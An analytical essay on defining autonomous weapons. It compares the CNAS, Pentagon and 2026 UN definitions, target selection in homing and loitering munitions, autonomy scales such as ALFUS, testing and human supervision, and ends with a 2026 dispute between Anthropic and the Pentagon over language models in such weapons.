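They propose a short basic definition to which people can add modules, such as one for learning in the field. A treaty could then prohibit weapons that learn in use without implying that all autonomous weapons do. Another module reads "autonomy of level n", and users must explain the levels themselves. This brings back levels of autonomy, which the Defense Science Board rejected for good reasons.

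### Testing, updates and supervision

Even if the definition leaves out sophistication, sophistication affects how people can control a weapon with a given function and command relationship. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, the trust people can have in its performance. That trust comes mainly from testing. The American directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in Scharre's (2023) notes on the revised version, requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software, as well as realistic tests.

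Testers can read the rules of a rule-based system as well as try them out. After the Tornado shooting, the British board of inquiry could identify the criteria that were too broad. A trained classifier has no such list of criteria to correct, so testers depend much more heavily on trials. If a system completes n independent trials without an error, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials.

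The figure holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use and the system has not changed since. War makes the first condition hard to meet. Scharre told Sauer that autonomous cars do very well on a track but struggle with rain, snow and cyclists, and that a military system also has an adversary trying to defeat it. That adversary can use camouflage or jamming to create situations the testers left out.

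Updates undermine the second condition. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal checks on military systems, treats model updates, retraining and continuous learning in the field as the same problem. Each changes how the system behaves after its legal review, so the duty to review a new weapon should apply again. Repeating the review after an occasional update is laborious but feasible. A weapon that learns continuously would need constant review, unless lawyers can approve a range of future behaviour in advance.

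European regulators face that question with civilian products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the behaviour of continually learning systems as "non-stationary by design". A draft European standard would let a manufacturer treat changes from learning as planned maintenance if it documents beforehand what may change and how well the system should perform. Under the EU's AI Act, a change can count as a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment. The European Commission has not settled whether drift counts as foreseen when its limits are known but its path is unpredictable. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but a military reviewer who approved a learning weapon would have to answer the same question.

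An enemy can also influence what a weapon learns. Areej warns that deception and electronic warfare can distort the data from which it adapts. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of intelligence and sensor data, and a lock that rejects data that fails a check of its origin. These measures would help against forged data but do little against a convoy of decoys, because the sensor images of the decoys would be genuine.

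The difficulty for an operator supervising the roadside device is knowing when to stop it from firing. If it uses a pressure plate, the operator knows to look out for lorries. If it uses a fixed classifier, the operator may learn from experience that the classifier does badly at dusk. If the classifier keeps learning, that experience goes out of date, possibly without the operator noticing.

Scharre worries that a "veneer of superhuman-ness" leads people to overestimate such systems. This is his judgement, and he cited no experiment, though the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust a much less mysterious system. He also noted that people are good at recognising objects at a glance. C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets, shells and mortar rounds, uses this skill by having people verify the target visually, in addition to its automatic checks against false alarms. But the skill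 only helps operators who can see the target. They can't use it if the display shows only a label and a confidence score, and the score may be high even when the label is wrong, as it was with the banana.

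## Function: which decision the machine makes

A missile can use an image classifier that recognises trucks to follow a truck the pilot has chosen, or to select a truck itself. In both cases, the software may be the same and the pilot may be unable to call the missile back. But if the missile selects the truck, nobody has decided to attack that particular truck. Scharre and Horowitz base their definition of an autonomous weapon on this difference in function.

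### The tasks in an attack

Scharre and Horowitz divide an attack into tasks that either a person or a machine can perform. One of their examples is a pilot who fires a homing missile at an aircraft too far away to see.

| Task | What it involves | Who or what performs it in this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Detecting that something is there | The radar |
| Tracking | Following its movement | The radar and its computer |
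| Identifying | Working out what it is | The computer, though the pilot also considers its height, speed and radio identification signals |
| Cueing | Drawing a person's attention to it | The computer |
| Prioritising | Ranking several targets | The pilot or the computer |
| Selecting | Deciding to attack this aircraft | The pilot |
| Timing the shot | Choosing when to fire | The pilot, though some weapons automate it |
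| Homing | Steering onto the target | The missile |
| Detonation | Setting off the warhead | The missile |

Machines perform most of the tasks here, and the pilot has no picture of the other aircraft. The weapon system is still semi-autonomous because the pilot selects the target. That decision depends on correct identification, and a misidentification led the Patriot crew to shoot down the British Tornado.

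Lundgren and Wood use a similar military list: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Scharre and Horowitz's examples do not include the last step, checking what the attack achieved. This step matters if a machine can launch a second strike after judging that the first failed. Lundgren and Wood also point out that splitting the same tasks between a person and a machine can be harmless or worrying, depending on who does which. They are much less concerned about a machine that tracks a target a person has identified than about one that finds a target and hands it to a person to track.

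### Why target selection is the decisive task

The Pentagon's 2012 directive defines target selection as determining that a particular target or specific group of targets is to be attacked. Scharre and Horowitz give several reasons for treating target selection as the task that makes a weapon autonomous.

One reason is that automating tasks other than target selection often leaves a person's choice of target intact. A missile that can change its route to avoid air defences, or release flares, has more autonomy than one that can't, but it still attacks what the person chose. Homing can increase human control. Guided bombs allow an air force to hit one building, or one floor of it, where earlier air forces bombed whole cities. The more accurate the bomb, the more closely the result matches what a person decided. If the machine selects the target, nobody has made a decision about that target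 for the result to match.

They also argue from common usage. People find killer robots chilling because they would select targets without authorisation, and the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch, Heyns and the Red Cross had all included target selection in their definitions. Selecting targets without authorisation also separates the future weapons that worry campaigners from most weapons in service.

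The last of these points is partly circular. Scharre and Horowitz start from the premise that autonomous weapons, however people define them, generally do not exist yet, and then favour a definition that fits this premise. The point won't persuade anyone who thinks armies have had autonomous weapons since the 1940s. The argument about control is better because it does not depend on which weapons already exist.

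### Homing and searching

The clearest example of a homing munition is the German Zaunkönig, or Wren, a torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, rather than releasing it to search for one, and the homing device corrected their aim.

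Modern anti-radar weapons are harder to tell apart. The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) and the Israeli Harpy both home in on the signals of an enemy radar and destroy it. Scharre and Horowitz compare them using these figures:

| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 90 km | 500 km |
| Top speed | Over 1,200 km/h | 185 km/h |
| Time in the air | About 4.5 minutes | At least 2.7 hours |
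| What the crew chooses | A particular radar | An area and a class of target |

The times are range divided by speed: 90/1,200 of an hour is 4.5 minutes, and 500/185 is 2.7 hours, or 162 minutes. The Harpy flies between five and six times as far as the HARM but stays in the air 36 times as long. It can fly a search pattern and wait for someone to switch on a radar its crew didn't know about. A HARM fired without a radar in view would probably run out of fuel before it found one.

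The extra time also makes any human choice outdated. If a truck carrying a radar drives off at 40 km/h as the weapon launches, it will have gone 3 km after 4.5 minutes and could be 108 km away after 2.7 hours.

A loitering munition can search for targets, unlike a homing missile, so the choice of target moves from the crew to the machine. This does not require a better seeker. Scharre and Horowitz note that the munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than those on a homing missile, which may also recognise only a general class of targets. The command relationship after launch does not explain the difference either, since a crew may be unable to recall either weapon.

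However, the HARM's short flight makes searching impractical, not impossible. A crew could still fire one towards a valley where it suspected there was a radar, hoping the enemy would switch the radar on within four minutes. The missile would be the same, but nobody would have chosen a particular radar for it to attack. Scharre and Horowitz accept that a weapon's specifications are not enough to classify it and that the procedures for its use must also be considered. Lundgren and Wood, by contrast, count anti-radiation missiles among the weapons that have met the usual definition of an autonomous weapon for decades.

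The encapsulated torpedo mine is a borderline case. It lies underwater until a passing ship activates it, then opens and releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. The torpedo may home much as the Wren did, but no crew has chosen the ship. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that the mine in effect selects and engages targets by itself, and is arguably closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine. The United States had retired its own torpedo mines by 2015, while Russia and China had one, the PMK-2, in service.

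Ordinary mines are harder to fit into the framework. Nobody decides which ship or person will set one off, so by function alone a mine seems to be an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz follow the usual practice of excluding mines because mines are simple and therefore predictable, don't move, and are in roughly known places. These are reasonable grounds for treating mines differently, but none of them concerns who selects the target, and using simplicity as a reason brings sophistication back into the definition. Lundgren and Wood think the usual definition includes landmines.

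### What SIPRI found in 2017

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), surveyed the functions that militaries had already automated. Like the CNAS paper, it treated the technology, the human's role and the function as separate matters. One chapter explains how reactive and deliberative machines work. The next covers the functions in turn, and its section on targeting includes Human Rights Watch's version of the in-, on- and out-of-the-loop categories.

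They sorted the uses of autonomy into five groups:

- mobility
- targeting
- intelligence
- interoperability, which includes machines working together in swarms
- health management, in which a system monitors its own condition.

Target selection is therefore a small part of what they covered. They advised the UN experts to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" rather than autonomous weapons as a category, and to look beyond targeting to swarms and intelligence processing.

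Within targeting, they found that software for recognising targets had existed since the 1970s but still did badly in cluttered surroundings and poor weather. Apart from defensive systems, loitering weapons were the only type known to find and attack targets by themselves, and people set their search time, search area and class of targets in advance.

CNAS found only one loitering munition in service in 2015, the Harpy, which Israel had sold to four countries. By 2017, the word "loitering" no longer established whether a person or the weapon selected the target, because some loitering weapons could not attack by themselves. SIPRI mapped the countries that had each kind separately. Its findings are now out of date too. If the reports from Ukraine in 2026 are right, small quadcopters have also attacked targets that no person chose.

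### The CNAS and Pentagon definitions

Scharre and Horowitz put target selection at the centre of three definitions:

- **Autonomous weapon system.** A weapon system intended, once activated, to select and engage targets when no human has decided to attack those specific targets.
- **Human-supervised autonomous weapon system.** The same, except that operators can monitor the system and halt it if necessary.
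- **Semi-autonomous weapon.** A weapon system that uses autonomy in one or more targeting tasks, but is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that a human has decided to attack.

Scharre and Horowitz use the word "decided" only for people, to avoid having to settle whether a machine can make a decision in the full sense, with what that might imply about intelligence and free will.

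They also suggested dropping the word "autonomous" and calling the weapons *self-targeted* and *human-targeted*. These names are useful because they include the function. But without an explanation, readers may well think a "human-targeted weapon" is one aimed at humans. Neither the Pentagon nor the UN group has replaced "autonomous" in its definitions.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It defined a semi-autonomous system by what people intend it to attack. Some weapons seem to meet both definitions. For example, a missile that locks on after launch can attack whatever matches its parameters, but the pilot intends it to attack only one aircraft. The directive dealt with this by listing such missiles as semi-autonomous.

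Scharre and Horowitz removed the overlap by using "intended" in both definitions. This also avoids Lundgren and Wood's objection that a rule about what a weapon "can" do would not, read strictly, cover one that is temporarily broken. The disadvantage is that an inspector cannot measure intention the way they can measure a missile's range. It is also unclear whose intention counts when a crew uses a weapon in a way its designers did not intend, as with the HARM fired into the valley.

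The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the central test. The new definition, which the United States quoted in a statement to the UN group, refers to "an operator" instead of "a human operator". In a working paper on target selection, Aurel Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the decision remains a human one. The revision also renamed "human-supervised" systems "operator-supervised", and they still count as autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), semi-autonomous weapons still include some "fire and forget" missiles, which strike targets that a person has identified.

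According to the US statement, the military wrote its definition after surveying its own practice and meant it to describe weapons like Aegis and Phalanx. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that autonomous weapons generally do not exist, even though Scharre and Horowitz treat such defences as a notable exception.

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. It said the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The wording was still in dispute in July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update.

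### The UN wording of 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons worked on a common definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

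The draft added that a system still counts if an operator sets the parameters of the target. Without this addition, a government could argue that the person who enters "enemy radars" into a Harpy has selected its targets. The CNAS paper uses the same distinction, between describing a class of targets and choosing a particular one, to separate loitering munitions from homing munitions.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Lundgren and Wood quote the agreed wording, which also requires that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft instead included systems that people could use without killing anyone. Lundgren and Wood think the new phrase leaves the definition far too broad, because even a system designed to attack only objects can kill someone if debris falls on a town.

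The paragraph was under discussion until the end. In August the Red Cross urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition in the July draft (ICRC, 2026). On 31 August the chair suggested further changes to the paragraph, according to the UN disarmament office's list of documents (UNODA, 2026).

| Definition | Function | Command relationship | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2012 and 2023 | Selecting and engaging | No further intervention by an operator; includes supervised systems | Not used |
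| Scharre and Horowitz, 2015 | Selecting and engaging | No human decision on the specific targets; includes supervised systems | Not used |
| UN group, 2026 | Identifying, selecting and engaging, with possible loss of life | No intervention by a person operating the system | Not used |

Each of these definitions names a function and specifies the human's relationship to the machine in that function. The UN wording also names identification, which could make it narrower. Suppose analysts identify 20 enemy vehicles and load the list into a drone, which then decides which ones to attack and when. Because people did the identifying, a government could argue that the drone falls outside the UN definition, though it might fall inside the Pentagon's because it selects and engages targets. Taddeo and Blanchard avoid this problem by writing "identify, select or attack", but the "or" means their definition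 would also cover some weapons that only home in on a target a person chose.

The report doesn't require sophistication, whereas earlier UK and Chinese definitions required machines far more advanced than a Harpy. Both governments welcomed the consensus report at a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Doing so doesn't oblige either of them to change its national definition.

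The UN definition is not currently binding. The group asked the convention's review conference to endorse its conclusions "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so states could reopen the wording even after endorsing it. When the conference ended on 21 November 2026, it gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), which reports the outcome, does not mention an endorsement of the definition.

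States disagree about what should happen next. Austria had wanted the conference to open negotiations on a protocol based on the agreed text. Türkiye insisted, in another United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not form the basis of a binding instrument. The September wording is therefore a common starting point that the experts may keep or change.

### The objection about homing weapons

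All of these definitions depend on the word "select". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from Air University, reports that the scholar Heather Roff criticised the Pentagon's definition because both "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation. If selecting means picking one of several objects that a sensor detects, many homing missiles already do it.

Scharre and Horowitz discuss this objection in a footnote, where they present it as the claim that a homing munition selects its own targets because it has a seeker. They refer readers to a reply by Mark Gubrud, a physicist who had criticised their views, and to *The Killer Robots Are Here*, an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof.

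The critics' best example is the missile that locks on after launch. It carries no data about the particular aircraft the pilot wants to hit. It flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. If two aircraft do, the missile's software determines which one it attacks. The Harpy does the same over a larger area and for longer, so the critics conclude that the two weapons differ only in degree.

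Scharre and Horowitz reply that, if this were right, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". This reply is weak because the weapons may have existed that long, and the debate may be about how many more tasks to give them. Armies might also have learned from long use how to handle short searches safely, which would be little evidence that long ones are safe.

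Their other reply is that using a munition against a target a person has chosen differs significantly from sending a weapon to search a wide area. This reply is stronger, because "select" has two meanings. The missile selects by picking out a signal, while the pilot selects in the directive's sense, by determining that a particular aircraft is one to attack. Pilots then use tactics and procedures to ensure that only this aircraft is in view when the seeker switches on.

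Those procedures can fail, and the 2012 directive required only that they "maximize the probability" of the seeker finding the right targets. If an airliner strays into the seeker's view, the missile may hit it even though nobody decided to attack it. Scharre and Horowitz would presumably call this an error by a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas a Harpy that destroys a radar nobody knew about is working as intended.

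The distinction is convincing when such errors are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that another aircraft comes into view in one launch out of 100. The pilot can fairly claim to have chosen the target. If it happens in one launch out of three, because the missile flies further and its seeker covers more sky, the pilot still intends to hit a particular aircraft but has much less control over which one the missile hits. The CNAS definition sets no error rate above which the pilot no longer counts as having chosen the target. The critics are therefore right that there is a continuum between homing and searching, but this doesn't make a HARM and a Harpy equivalent.

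### Groups of targets and marked targets

The definitions also allow a person to choose "a specific group of targets". Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the sensor fuzed weapon, which releases several guided submunitions over a group of tanks. It can't loiter or search over several kilometres, so whoever launches it has to know which group of vehicles to attack.

Suppose there are eight tanks at a crossroads and the weapon has four submunitions. The commander has decided to attack the group, but the seekers determine which four tanks they hit. This gives the machine some influence over who dies, although the commander has accepted the destruction of any of the eight. If a farmer's tractor arrives after launch and a submunition hits it, the weapon has attacked something outside the group the commander chose. The short flight makes this unlikely.

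A group can also be so broad that choosing it is hardly a choice of targets. "All the tanks in this valley" might mean eight tanks that a scout has just counted, or whatever tanks a weapon finds there during the next three hours. A useful test is whether someone decided before launch which targets were in the group. The scout's eight tanks pass this test, but the soldiers and truck that Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly hit near Chasiv Yar do not, because the drones' instructions were to destroy anything in the area. If everything in an area counted as a "specific group", nearly every loitering munition would count as a human-targeted weapon.

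Similar reasoning applies to a drone that finishes an attack by itself. Suppose an operator sees a truck on a video feed and marks it. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone follows the marked truck for the last kilometre and hits it. The operator can no longer stop the drone once the link is cut, but the operator selected the target and the drone only homed in on it. Under the CNAS definitions the drone is semi-autonomous, like a missile that locks on before launch. It also seems to fall outside the UN definition, since a person identified and selected the target.

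The choice of target can pass from the operator to the machine during an attack. Suppose an operator marks a truck and the drone loses sight of it behind some trees. When a truck comes out on the other side, the drone's software has to determine whether it is the same one. If the software accepts any truck, the drone may attack a vehicle the operator never saw, and the machine will have chosen the target. Designers can prevent this by making the drone break off when it loses the marked truck, or reduce the risk by letting it search only for a few seconds and close to where the truck disappeared.

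When operators mark a place rather than an object, they may leave the software to select the target. In Zaporizhzhia, Russian operators reportedly chose the petrol station and left the drone's software to find a propane tank. If the operators had decided to destroy that station, the software was only choosing where to hit it. But if they would have accepted any propane tank in the neighbourhood, the software was selecting the target. The drone's code could be the same in both cases, so investigators would also need to know what the operators had decided before they launched the drone.

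## Whether the three dimensions are independent

Scharre and Horowitz state that the three dimensions are independent. If so, a machine's place in one should not determine its place in the others. The claim is easiest to test on whole systems, because most machines perform several functions and people may control each one differently.

### Describing a whole system

In the UN talk published by CNAS, Scharre suggested working out the command relationship for each task separately. A full profile of the system also includes how sophisticated the machine is at each task.

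The table profiles five systems. The first four are typical versions, and the fifth, a target-recommendation program, is invented. A dash means no machine performs the function.

| System | Function | Command relationship | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable thermostat | Setting the timetable | A person does it | – |
| | Switching the heating on and off | Out of the loop while the owner is away | Simple rules |
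| Self-driving car | Choosing the destination | A person does it | – |
| | Planning the route | In the loop: the passenger confirms it | Rules |
| | Steering and braking | On the loop: the passenger can take over | Trained networks and rules |
| Supervised missile defence | Setting the criteria for a threat | A person does it | – |
| | Identifying and tracking | On the loop | Rules |
| | Target selection | On the loop | Rules |
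| | Guiding the interceptor | On the loop: the crew can abort it | Rules |
| Search-and-attack munition | Choosing the area and class of target | A person does it | – |
| | Flying the search pattern | Out of the loop | Simple rules |
| | Target selection | Out of the loop | Simple rules |
| | Homing | Out of the loop | Simple rules |
| Target-recommendation program | Identifying possible targets | Out of the loop: nobody checks what it discards | Trained classifier |
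| | Ranking them | On the loop: an officer can reorder the list | Trained model |
| | Target selection | In the loop: an officer must approve each target | Trained model |

The command relationship depends on circumstances as well as design. A thermostat's owner is on the loop at home but out of the loop at work. A missile crew can abort an interceptor in flight, but a gun crew can't stop a shell after firing it.

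A single label for the whole system would hide some of this. The makers of the target-recommendation program could call it semi-autonomous, because an officer approves every target. But the human is out of the loop when the program discards objects, so the officer never hears about a rocket launcher that it mistakes for a lorry.

### Why there is no total

Scharre and Horowitz describe autonomy as existing on "three spectrums simultaneously", which suggests that each machine has a position in a three-dimensional space. This works fairly well for command relationship and sophistication, because each has an order, but functions such as steering and homing are categories with no inherent order. People could rank functions by risk, but that scale would measure risk rather than function.

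Counting rows doesn't give a total either, because the result depends on how we divide the rows. In the car's profile, the machine acts without waiting in one row out of three. If we split "steering and braking" into steering, braking, accelerating and changing lanes, it does so in four rows out of six, even though the car hasn't changed.

*Autonomy of Weapon Systems* (Alwardt and Krüger, 2016) places weapons in a three-dimensional space. It could do this because it replaced function with the complexity of the environment, graded from 1 to 4. The other two dimensions are "system intelligence", graded from 1 to 7, and human control, graded from 1 to 4, where 4 means no control. An anti-personnel mine scores 1 for intelligence, 4 for control and 1 for environment. None of these scores measures a machine's function, so a smoke alarm in a barracks would presumably get the same three. It also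 has a very simple sensor, stays in one place and goes off without human approval.

A single score for control can also obscure whether people can intervene after launch. Alwardt and Krüger give a cruise missile the score for total human control because people programmed its actions in advance, but some cruise missiles have no link through which anyone could redirect them. A profile can record both that people chose the target and that nobody can intervene during the flight.

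They propose marking the regions of their space where using a weapon may break the law, such as the region for a simple machine that acts alone among civilians. This is one advantage over a profile, which doesn't show that risk unless its author adds the environment.

### The independence claim as a point about concepts

Calling the three dimensions independent can mean that they are separate ideas or that they vary separately in real machines. They could be separate ideas and still tend to vary together, just as height and weight are separate measurements but tall people tend to weigh more.

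We can test the first sense by keeping one function, target selection, fixed and looking for a machine in every combination of the other two dimensions.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip wire | The wire rings a bell, and a soldier decides whether to set off a charge | The wire starts a 30-second timer, and the charge goes off unless a soldier watching the path cancels it | The wire sets off the charge with nobody watching |
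| Drone with a trained classifier | The drone reports a truck and waits for approval | The drone attacks the truck unless its operator stops it | The drone attacks the truck without a radio link |

All six arrangements are possible. Machines in the same row differ only in command relationship, while those in the same column share a command relationship but differ in sophistication. Replacing the charge and the warhead with a floodlight changes only the function, and all six arrangements are still possible. Some real weapons also come close to differing in only one dimension, such as the HARM and the Harpy, which differ mainly in whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

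Function and command relationship always change together if function is, as CNAS describes it, the type of decision "being automated". If a person is in the loop for target selection, the machine has not taken over that decision. When a Patriot crew switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode, the command relationship changes, and so does the decision that the machine makes.

The three dimensions are separate if "function" means the task under discussion, whether a human or the machine performs it. The profile uses the word this way. Patriot has a row for target selection in both modes, and switching between them changes only the entry for command relationship.

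Scharre and Horowitz need the dimensions to be independent only in the conceptual sense. They wrote that more sophisticated reasoning "does not necessarily equate" to giving the machine control over more tasks, which rules out a logical connection but allows a tendency. Their explanation of missile defences relies on such a tendency, since they say countries gave up approving each shot because there was no time for it. Conceptual independence is enough for defining terms, but a government that promises to keep people in the loop while making everything else faster and more complex also needs the dimensions to be independent in practice.

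### How the dimensions affect each other in practice

Sophistication makes more functions possible. The Harpy can select a radar with a simple seeker because the radar transmits a signal that the seeker can detect. A tank parked among lorries is harder to find. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a loitering munition with an image classifier trained to recognise targets such as Russian tanks. It checks images until it finds a match, then attacks. A trip wire could not do this, so automating the task requires a more sophisticated machine. Alwardt and Krüger call their own three dimensions independent, but add that some areas of use may demand a certain degree of intelligence.

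How much sophistication a function requires depends on where the machine operates. In February 2015 Scharre wrote that undersea vehicles could already carry out missions without direct supervision, partly because they meet fewer obstacles. He thought ground vehicles could not yet navigate cluttered terrain without communications.

A weapon can become more sophisticated without people handing over any more functions to it. Scharre and Horowitz point out that designers can use automatic target recognition to make sure a weapon hits only the target a person chose.

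**Speed makes approving each shot impractical.** Suppose ten missiles arrive together, leaving 20 seconds in which to fire, and an operator needs 8 seconds to approve each shot. The operator has time to approve only two shots, so the defenders must let some missiles through, let the machine fire by itself, or have the operator approve a whole group of shots at once.

Faster machines can also give people more time. If a better radar detects the same missiles 20 seconds earlier, the operator has 40 seconds and can approve five shots. Automating detection therefore helps to keep a human in the loop, provided the armed forces give the operator the extra time.

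Competition makes this less likely. In his chapter of the NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, Scharre argues that an automated decision need not be as good as a human one if its speed gives enough of an advantage. When both sides automate, each shortens the time the other has to respond. He had warned the UN delegates about a "flash war", by analogy with 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms interacted too fast for people to intervene and the US stock market lost nearly 10 per cent in a few minutes. The analogy has limits, because share prices recovered and exchanges can cancel trades, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

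**Opacity weakens supervision.** *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that people can work with a machine only if they can observe, understand and predict what it does. The paper borrows co-author David Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for capable machines that don't tell their operators what they are doing, why, or when they will finish. An operator may have a working off switch but not know when to press it. The weapon's profile still lists the operator as "on the loop", even though the operator is less able to supervise it.

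Opacity tends to increase with sophistication, but the two are different. The Patriot that shot down a British Tornado used fixed rules, but its crew saw only a symbol for an incoming missile. A simple machine with a poor display can be opaque, and designers can make a complicated one easier to supervise by showing the evidence behind its classifications.

These links can reinforce one another. An army that buys a better classifier can automate identification, which speeds up attacks. Its officers then have less time to approve each attack, so the army moves them from approving to supervising. Supervising depends on understanding the machine, and the new classifier is harder to understand than the rules it replaced. Checking only whether the off switch still works would miss most of these changes. The army could refuse any of these steps, and none follows from the definitions of the three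 dimensions.

### What ALFUS adds

ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, is an older scheme with three dimensions of its own. A working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed it in workshops from 2003 onwards. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe a system by these properties:

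- **Human independence.** How much of the sensing, planning, deciding and acting the system can do without people.
- **Mission complexity.** How hard the job is, given such things as time limits, required precision, cooperation with others, adversaries and rules of engagement.
- **Environmental complexity.** How difficult the surroundings are, including terrain, weather, light, moving objects and radio interference.

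The group added the mission and the environment because measuring autonomy only by independence from humans gave odd results. A washing machine needs no human help during a wash cycle, but the group did not want to call it highly autonomous just because of that.

In ALFUS, evaluators score a system on many measures, such as the percentage of a mission it plans and executes with its own processors. The score for each property is a weighted average of its measures. Huang and colleagues say the three scores could be averaged into one number, but call the result "probably an over-simplified index".

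Very different machines can have the same index. In a made-up example, the index is the average of three scores out of 10. A washing machine, which works by itself in an easy setting, might score 10 for human independence, 1 for its mission and 1 for its environment, which gives an index of 4. A rescue robot that a person steers remotely through a collapsed building, a much harder setting, might score 1, 5 and 6, which also gives an index of 4.

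The difficulty of the situation is the most useful factor that ALFUS captures and the CNAS scheme omits. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do. A delivery robot that works well in a warehouse may be dangerous in a crowded street, but its CNAS profile would be the same in both places because its functions, command relationship and software do not change.

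ALFUS does not separate the dimensions as cleanly. Human independence resembles the command relationship, but a system also scores higher on it if it can produce complex plans, which is closer to sophistication. Huang and colleagues also list required human independence among the factors that can make a mission complex. A mission can score high for complexity whether its purpose is to map a minefield or to attack people. The group excluded missiles from its scope, so it had less need to ask which system selects a target.

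Other researchers still want a single number for autonomy, sometimes for a practical reason. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes a way to score other people's machines, whose design an observer can't inspect. He compares the machine's actions with a list of what a human would do. The score is the edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and he converts it to a level from 1 to 5.

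He claims to infer only a minimum level and presents the measure as a theoretical proposal. But the measure can't identify the command relationship. A remote-controlled car and a self-driving car that make the same turns would get the same score, even though a human drives the first and there may be nobody who can stop the second.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy into *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. Problems arise when the two don't match.

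NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could have done more by themselves, but the consequences of failure were so serious that a large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, which they call over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. When a machine has little of either quality, its operators have to do most of the work, and when it has plenty of both, the remaining problem is that people find it hard to understand.

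Self-directedness is close to CNAS's command relationship, but sophistication is a poor substitute for self-sufficiency, because a more complicated machine isn't always more competent. A thermostat is simple but self-sufficient in a house, though it might fail outdoors in Antarctica. None of the three CNAS dimensions covers competence in a particular situation, so they can't by themselves show whether a machine has been given too much freedom or too little.

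Bradshaw and colleagues also raise a problem for the profile method. In practice, automating one task changes the others and creates new ones, although engineers have long tried to divide work between people and machines as if each function could be moved without affecting the rest. When Patriot's computer took over target selection, the crew acquired the new task of watching a system that was nearly always right.

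Profiles are still useful, but they need revising as a whole. Whoever changes one entry should check the other rows and add any supervisory work the change has created, because a profile that lists only the machine's tasks will make automation look simpler than it is.

### The factors that CNAS left outside

Scharre and Horowitz themselves said that other features of a weapon may be "equally if not more important" than its autonomy in attacking targets. They named several such features, none of which falls under the three dimensions.

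- **Mobility.** A gun fixed at a border poses a different risk from one that can move.
- **Area.** A mobile weapon confined to a small area differs from one that can patrol widely.
- **Environment.** There is less clutter under the sea than on land, and fewer civilians.
- **Type of target.** Attacking objects carries a different risk to civilians from attacking people.
- **Destructive power.** A malfunctioning bomber can do far more damage than a malfunctioning machine gun.

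Suppose a fixed gun and a loitering munition select targets with the same classifier, and nobody can intervene. Their profiles for target selection are the same. The gun has a range of 1 km, so it covers about 3 square kilometres. The munition searches a strip 1 km wide at 200 km/h for two hours, covering 400 square kilometres. It can therefore make mistakes over an area more than 100 times as large, among people who may not know it is there.

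A single safety score for undersea use would be a mistake, because the environment can reduce one danger and increase another. Scharre told the UN delegates that using autonomous weapons undersea or in space might be less of a concern for someone worried mainly about civilian casualties, but could be quite troubling for someone worried about how wars start.

The simplest remedy is to list these factors above the profile as the conditions under which it applies. They describe the whole weapon and its use, so they don't need an entry in every row. If the army moves the weapon to a town or fits a larger warhead, the functions may stay the same, but any judgement that the weapon was safe enough needs to be reviewed.

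### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had a public dispute with the Pentagon in which the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" came up. Horowitz discussed the dispute in his interview with Schneider. He is well informed but not neutral, since he oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. His summary of Anthropic's position is friendly, though he wasn't speaking for the company.

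The claims in his account concern different things:

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Anthropic objects to its models powering "fully autonomous weapons" | Command relationship, with the function left unclear |
| Large language models are not right for such weapons | Sophistication, and above all competence |
| The Pentagon was not using them this way or discussing it | A combination: a language model performing target selection with nobody in the loop |
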